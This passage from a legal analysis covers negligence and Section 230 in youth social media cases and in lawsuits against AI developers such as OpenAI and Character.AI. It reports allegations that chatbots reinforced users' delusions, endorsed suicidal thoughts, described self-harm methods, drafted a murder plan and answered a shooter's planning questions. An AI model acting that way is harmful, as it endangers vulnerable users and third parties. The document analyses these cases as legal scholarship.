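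Kuhl refused to grant summary judgment on 5 November 2025. Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to watch other people's content. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl answered that a feature can itself be harmful even if it works by keeping someone looking at harmful posts. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. The expert witness Bagot was prepared to testify that such features could cause the kinds of harm she described. A jury therefore had to decide whether the design or the content was responsible.

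Kuhl rejected the causal argument that had succeeded in *MySpace*, noting that California courts do not give a company immunity merely because the plaintiff would have had no claim without somebody else's content. The First Amendment argument failed for a related reason. She had already distinguished *Moody* on the ground that endless scrolling, unlike an editor's choice of material, affects how people use an app regardless of what the posts say.

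The warning claim also survived, although K.G.M. had never read Instagram's terms of service. Her expert called for large, prominent warnings rather than another clause in the terms. Her mother had learned of the dangers only from the television programme *60 Minutes* and testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

Meta had also asked for separate rulings on twenty injuries, features and warnings. Kuhl said that California procedure did not allow this, because summary adjudication must dispose of a whole claim, defence or issue of duty. Gonzalez Rogers had separated the protected features from the unprotected ones before trial, whereas Kuhl left much of that work to the jury in Los Angeles. Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* reports that Kuhl also let the companies put their immunity and free-speech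 arguments to jurors. The jurors, who have no legal training, therefore have the hard task of separating the harm done by a feed from the harm done by its content.

Snap and ByteDance settled before the trial, according to EdSurge's *Why the Social Media Addiction Case Isn't Over Yet* (2026). In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million. Half was compensation, for which the jury held Meta 70 percent responsible and YouTube 30 percent. The rest was punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The companies failed to get the verdict overturned in the trial court and appealed in July. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the jury never considered product liability, because Kuhl had ruled that the apps were not products.

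In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state. The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had used "unconscionable" trade practices that exploited children's inexperience, according to Education Week (2026). These were breaches of consumer protection law, so the state did not need to prove a duty of care in negligence.

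Meta then agreed in August to pay other states up to $17.1 billion to settle their claims. The agreement does not bind individual plaintiffs, according to lawyers cited in the California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026).

The sums may persuade other companies to settle or change their apps, but verdicts and settlements do not set precedent, because a jury decides only the facts of one case and a settlement is a contract. Kuhl's decision to let the negligence claim go to a jury is the important ruling on duty, but other judges are free to disagree with it because she is a trial judge. The *K.G.M.* appeal could produce a precedent that they have to follow.

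### A defence to liability

Meta tried to get an appellate ruling on Section 230 before the states' case went to trial. In federal court, a party must usually wait for the final judgment before appealing. Some immunities from suit are an exception, because someone with a right not to stand trial loses it for good once the trial happens. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it such a right.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed on 10 August 2026, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit, so the appeal was premature. It also refused to postpone a trial of claims by 29 state attorneys general that was due to begin two days later, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The judges did not say whether Gonzalez Rogers had applied Section 230 correctly, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group that had supported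 the plaintiffs, stresses in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the ruling. It has long argued that much of Section 230's value lies in ending weak cases early, before legal costs push a small website into deleting lawful speech. The statute partly supports this view, since subsection (e)(3) says that "no cause of action may be brought", as well as that no liability may be imposed. A company can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case at the outset, and many do so successfully, but it can no longer halt the case for an appeal each time a judge refuses. This will matter less to Meta than to a small forum that cannot afford to go through a trial before it can appeal.

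Large verdicts may delay appellate rulings on design claims, because they give companies a reason to settle, and a company that settles before judgment has nothing to appeal.

### The school districts

School districts sued for their own losses, saying compulsive use of social media had forced them to hire counsellors, train teachers, repair vandalised bathrooms and buy magnetic pouches to lock up phones. They had to show that a company's duty of care extended beyond the children who used its apps to the institutions that dealt with the consequences.

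In June 2024, Kuhl rejected claims by four school districts in California, Florida, Rhode Island and Washington. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that she thought there must be limits on liability. If a school can recover the cost of helping a distressed student, it is hard to say why the student's doctor or a parent's employer could not recover theirs. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, called the conclusion obvious and said that the districts had in effect admitted to failing their students.

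Gonzalez Rogers reached a different result four months later. The companies argued that the schools' injuries were too remote and merely derived from their students' injuries. In the federal court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she mostly disagreed, calling negligence a "flexible mechanism" for dealing with new ways of causing harm. The districts had alleged that the companies deliberately targeted schools. One Meta document included the line "winning schools is the way to win with teens". If the allegation is true, the schools' injuries look less remote, though a company can recruit customers at a school without taking on a duty to the school.

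The judge did limit the school districts' claims. Her earlier rulings on Section 230 and the First Amendment applied to the districts too, and the companies were not responsible for losses caused by other people's unforeseeable acts. She later refused to let the companies appeal early on whether they owed the districts a duty, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Denied Prompt Appeal in Schools' Addiction Suit* reports.

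In 2026 she also refused to grant summary judgment against Breathitt County, a Kentucky school district whose case was to be the first school trial. Meta settled the case in May. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the district's lawyers as saying that another 1,200 districts still had claims.

In November 2026, the state appeal court rejected the four Californian districts' appeal, agreeing with Kuhl that they could not sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. At the August hearing, the judges had questioned whether negligence law lets a school recover expenses arising from harm to its students, as Dinzeo (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex.

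Federal judges applying California tort law normally follow the state's appellate courts unless they have good reason to think its Supreme Court would disagree. The decision therefore threatens California schools' claims before Gonzalez Rogers, but it is less of a threat to claims under other states' laws. It does not decide whether the companies owed K.G.M. a duty, because she sued over harm to herself.

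## Lawsuits against AI developers and the dispute over AI outputs, 2023 to 2026

In the social media cases, judges struggled to separate the harm done by a feed from the harm done by the posts in it. A chatbot's answers come from the developer's own software, so the developer looks less like a bystander and has a weaker defence under Section 230, which covers only information provided by someone else. But people who sue over ChatGPT and similar products must still show that the developer owed them a duty of care.

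### Who provides a chatbot's answer

At the February 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 is not fit for AI* reports that Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, take the same view. Neither Gorsuch's remark nor the sponsors' view binds a court, since judges often raise ideas at argument that they later drop, and legislators cannot settle what a law means years after passing it.

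The text of Section 230 is a better argument against immunity, since anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider. A developer can therefore lose protection even if the user is also partly responsible for the output.

Defenders of protection emphasise the user's contribution. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, set out the argument that an AI tool's output depends on what the user types, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in *Dyroff* to protect automatic recommendations and alerts. But those features passed on what other users had written, whereas a chatbot adds words that no user supplied.

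Developers might also argue that a chatbot merely "remixes" its training text. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects this argument for false statements that did not exist until the chatbot produced them. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has already encountered. The reply seems right, because people don't think a novelist merely distributes the novels she has read.

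The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it installed reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. That is a good reason to find the company not negligent, but it does not show that someone else wrote the output. Miers expects that AI will eventually need its own kind of immunity because users and models share authorship. Goldman has suggested that courts might treat users and models as "co-creators", a status with no clear precedent.

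Whether a developer is immune probably depends on the output. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that any ruling on immunity will depend on the technical details of the system. If someone asks a chatbot about a local builder and it repeats a customer's false review word for word, the customer provided that information, and the developer is in much the same position as a search engine. The Third Circuit's reasoning in *Anderson* might threaten the developer's immunity even here, although the user asked a question, much like someone who searches for a video.

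A summary of the review is a harder case. Condensing is ordinary editing, so a faithful summary has a fair claim to protection. But if the summary drops a crucial "not", as the editor does in Kozinski's example, the software has created a libel and the developer fails the material contribution test. In *Wolf River*, a company sued Google over an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. The company alleges that the overview contained claims about it that appeared nowhere on the internet, and cited sources that did not contain them.

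If a rival asks for a plan to frighten the builder out of business and the chatbot writes one, Section 230 should offer the developer little protection, because no third party provided the whole plan. The rival supplied the aim, and individual steps may appear on websites, but the chatbot selected the steps, combined them and tailored them to this builder.

### What courts and developers have done about Section 230

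As of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output, according to Daily Journal. A month later, in *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims under Section 230 from victims of an investment scam, who alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tools to help create fraudulent advertisements. The judge reasoned that if scammers asked for an advertisement promising enormous weekly returns and the tool added a line about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck", the scammers had not written that line and "it was all Meta".

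The example is well chosen, because the tool supplied some of the deception. The case would be closer if the tool had only corrected the grammar of a false promise the scammers had typed. Baran and colleagues also cite *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, for the rule that a platform keeps its protection when its AI tools merely increase engagement with an advertisement.

Baran and colleagues worry that treating Meta as the creator of the advertisements, rather than just a material contributor, exposes the company to claims that require no proof of intent. They seem to misread the material contribution test, which determines only whether Section 230 applies. The need to prove intent depends on the claim. In any case, *Bouck* is an early ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that the victims' allegations were true.

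AI developers have been reluctant to rely on Section 230. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, had not raised it in its best-known case by October 2025, and an expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that the defence was probably invalid. At a 2023 Senate hearing, a senator said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI, according to a transcript in Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*.

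OpenAI also left the defence out of *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests a tactical reason: a company that can win on other grounds need not risk an unfavourable precedent. OpenAI won in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia court thought ChatGPT's disclaimers would stop any reasonable person from taking the output as fact. The court also treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent.

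In November 2025, OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences to a suit over the suicide of a sixteen-year-old (Particle.news, *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*). This may not mean much, because defendants usually list every defence they might want later. A suit against xAI may test that defence more clearly. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that the company's Grok chatbot turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

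A developer that tells one judge a chatbot's answers are the company's own expression, protected by the First Amendment, will struggle to tell another judge that somebody else provided them. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that a feature generating new output could lose both protections. A developer can partly avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information rather than its own right to speak.

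### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had become absorbed in conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and was messaging it in his final moments, according to *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, by the plaintiffs' law firm AWKO Law. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the company had failed to intervene when he expressed thoughts of self-harm and had no meaningful age checks.

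In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that Garcia had adequately alleged that the company owed a duty of care because it created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app. Creating such a risk is misfeasance, so Garcia did not need to allege a special relationship between the company and her son. Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

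The companies had argued that the output of the chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM), was speech and that the First Amendment protected it even if it led to a suicide. According to Futurism, Conway replied that they "fail to articulate" why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Conway found only that the companies had not yet shown that the outputs were protected speech. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation on Garcia's side, overstates the ruling when it summarises it as holding that the outputs "are not protected speech". Wondrasek's *Beyond Section 230* also overstates it, presenting it as a decision that AI output is not third-party content. Character.AI had not raised Section 230, so Conway had no need to decide that.

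Judge Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal before trial (George Mason University, 2026). Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed what Conway had said about duty, and other judges do not have to follow it.

### Suits over suicide and violence

OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve of them in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths in these cases. Those who died were between sixteen and forty-eight years old.

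In *Raine*, the first of these cases, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the sixteen-year-old's death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also says he misused the service, since its terms forbid questions about self-harm and require parental consent for users under eighteen. A jury could weigh all of this when deciding causation and fault, but none of it shows that OpenAI owed him no duty. A manufacturer that expects children to break a rule may still have to make its product reasonably safe for those who do.

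When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the victim may never have used the product, and the attacker's crime comes between the chatbot and the injury. One suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He was deciding whether it overlapped too much with cases in state court, and did not decide whether OpenAI owed the mother a duty.

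In North Carolina, a plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

The most prominent suit is about the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026 (Martin 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). She alleges that over several months the gunman, a student there, discussed school shootings with ChatGPT, uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns and asked how many victims would attract national coverage. He also allegedly asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT answered weekday lunchtimes. The shooting took place around noon on a Thursday. She complains that ChatGPT gave him useful information and that OpenAI's system did not pass the conversations to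 a person for review.

OpenAI told Reuters reporter Novak Jones that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". In September it asked the federal court to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

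OpenAI's argument about foreseeability is fairly strong if each of the gunman's questions is considered separately. Many students want to know when a building is crowded, and many people read about Columbine. He also used ChatGPT for homework and dating advice, which would have made the pattern harder to see. The widow's best response is that OpenAI had all the questions in one place, and a reasonable developer would have built a system that considered them together.

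The argument also addresses only part of her case. The claim that OpenAI should have warned someone about this man depends on what it knew about him, but the claim that it designed ChatGPT carelessly depends on whether it should have expected some users to plan violence with it. In *Garcia*, Conway applied the same state's tort law and found that releasing a risky product created a duty, without asking whether the company knew about that particular boy. The judge in the shooting case does not have to follow that ruling, and could distinguish *Garcia* because the person who died there was the user.

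States have mostly avoided the problem of duty by suing over misleading safety claims, as New Mexico did against Meta. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, the first such suit by a state, and accused them of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight more states filed in October. They mainly allege that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not. Texas sued the same month under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

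### A flagged account and an attack

Suppose a man uses a chatbot for several weeks to plan an attack on a shopping centre. The developer's monitoring software flags his account, and an employee reads the conversations, but nobody tells the police. He carries out the attack and injures a woman who has never used the chatbot. She could sue the developer for failing to report him, for supplying the plan, or for designing a chatbot that encouraged him.

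Victims' families have sued OpenAI over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months before the attack but had not told the police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on a California suit by a woman known as Jane Doe. She alleges that OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but never warned the people named in his conversations. He apparently regained access, because OpenAI said it suspended the account in April 2026, the day before she sued. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

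The failure to report is nonfeasance, so the injured woman needs a special reason why the developer owed her a duty. She might cite *Tarasoff v. Regents*, a 1976 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist has a professional relationship with a limited number of patients, while a developer may have hundreds of millions of users, and this man never named her. She could also claim negligent undertaking, as the plaintiff does in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Under that rule, someone who undertakes to protect others must do it carefully, but usually only if carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the protection. She probably did not rely on the developer's monitoring, since she is unlikely to have heard of it.

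A duty based only on what monitoring reveals would give developers a reason to monitor less, as the *Prodigy* ruling discouraged services from moderating. Courts could weaken that incentive by asking what a reasonable developer would have noticed, and by limiting the duty to specific and credible threats.

Her claim is stronger if the developer left the account open. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026) pleads negligent entrustment, the claim that someone carelessly gave a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it, such as car keys to a drunk driver. Continuing to serve a man after reading his plans is an act, so a court need not find a special relationship to hold the developer liable for it.

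A developer that only stayed silent would not be aiding and abetting, because *Taamneh* requires culpable participation in the wrong, but one that knowingly kept helping the user might be. In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 is a weak defence to the reporting claim because the developer could have called the police without altering or removing any content. *Internet Brands* supports this view, but a developer would try to distinguish it because the company in that case had learned of the danger from an outside source, not from its users' messages.

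If she sues over the plan itself, she no longer has to show that the developer should have rescued her, because she is complaining about something its product did, which looks like misfeasance. The developer will say that the man could have found the same information in a library. This is a good argument about causation if the chatbot gave him only scattered facts, but a weak one if it solved problems he could not have solved alone.

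Aiding and abetting is harder to prove than negligence here, even though a tailored plan helps an attacker far more than an ordinary social media account does. A model can produce a plan without any employee knowing, and an automatic flag that nobody reads is weak evidence that the company wanted to help. The employee's knowledge matters only for what the chatbot supplied after the employee read the conversations. Section 230 should not protect a newly composed plan, though it might protect a web page the chatbot quoted.

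Her design claim would resemble Jane Doe's. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes Doe's allegation that OpenAI "prioritized engagement over safety" and removed safeguards that had required ChatGPT to reject false premises. Such encouragement is the developer's own conduct, so she has a good argument for a duty, even if the chatbot flatters all users equally. But the design does not amount to aiding and abetting unless the developer meant to assist attackers. Section 230 is unlikely to bar the claim, because she is challenging how the developer trained the chatbot, not anything a third party wrote.

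Causation may be the hardest part of the design claim. K.G.M. and Sewell Setzer were users allegedly harmed directly by the product, but this woman must persuade a jury that a more sceptical chatbot would have stopped a man from committing a crime. The chat logs could help her if they show him hesitating and the chatbot urging him on. If he had decided on the attack before opening the app, she would probably do better to sue over the plan.
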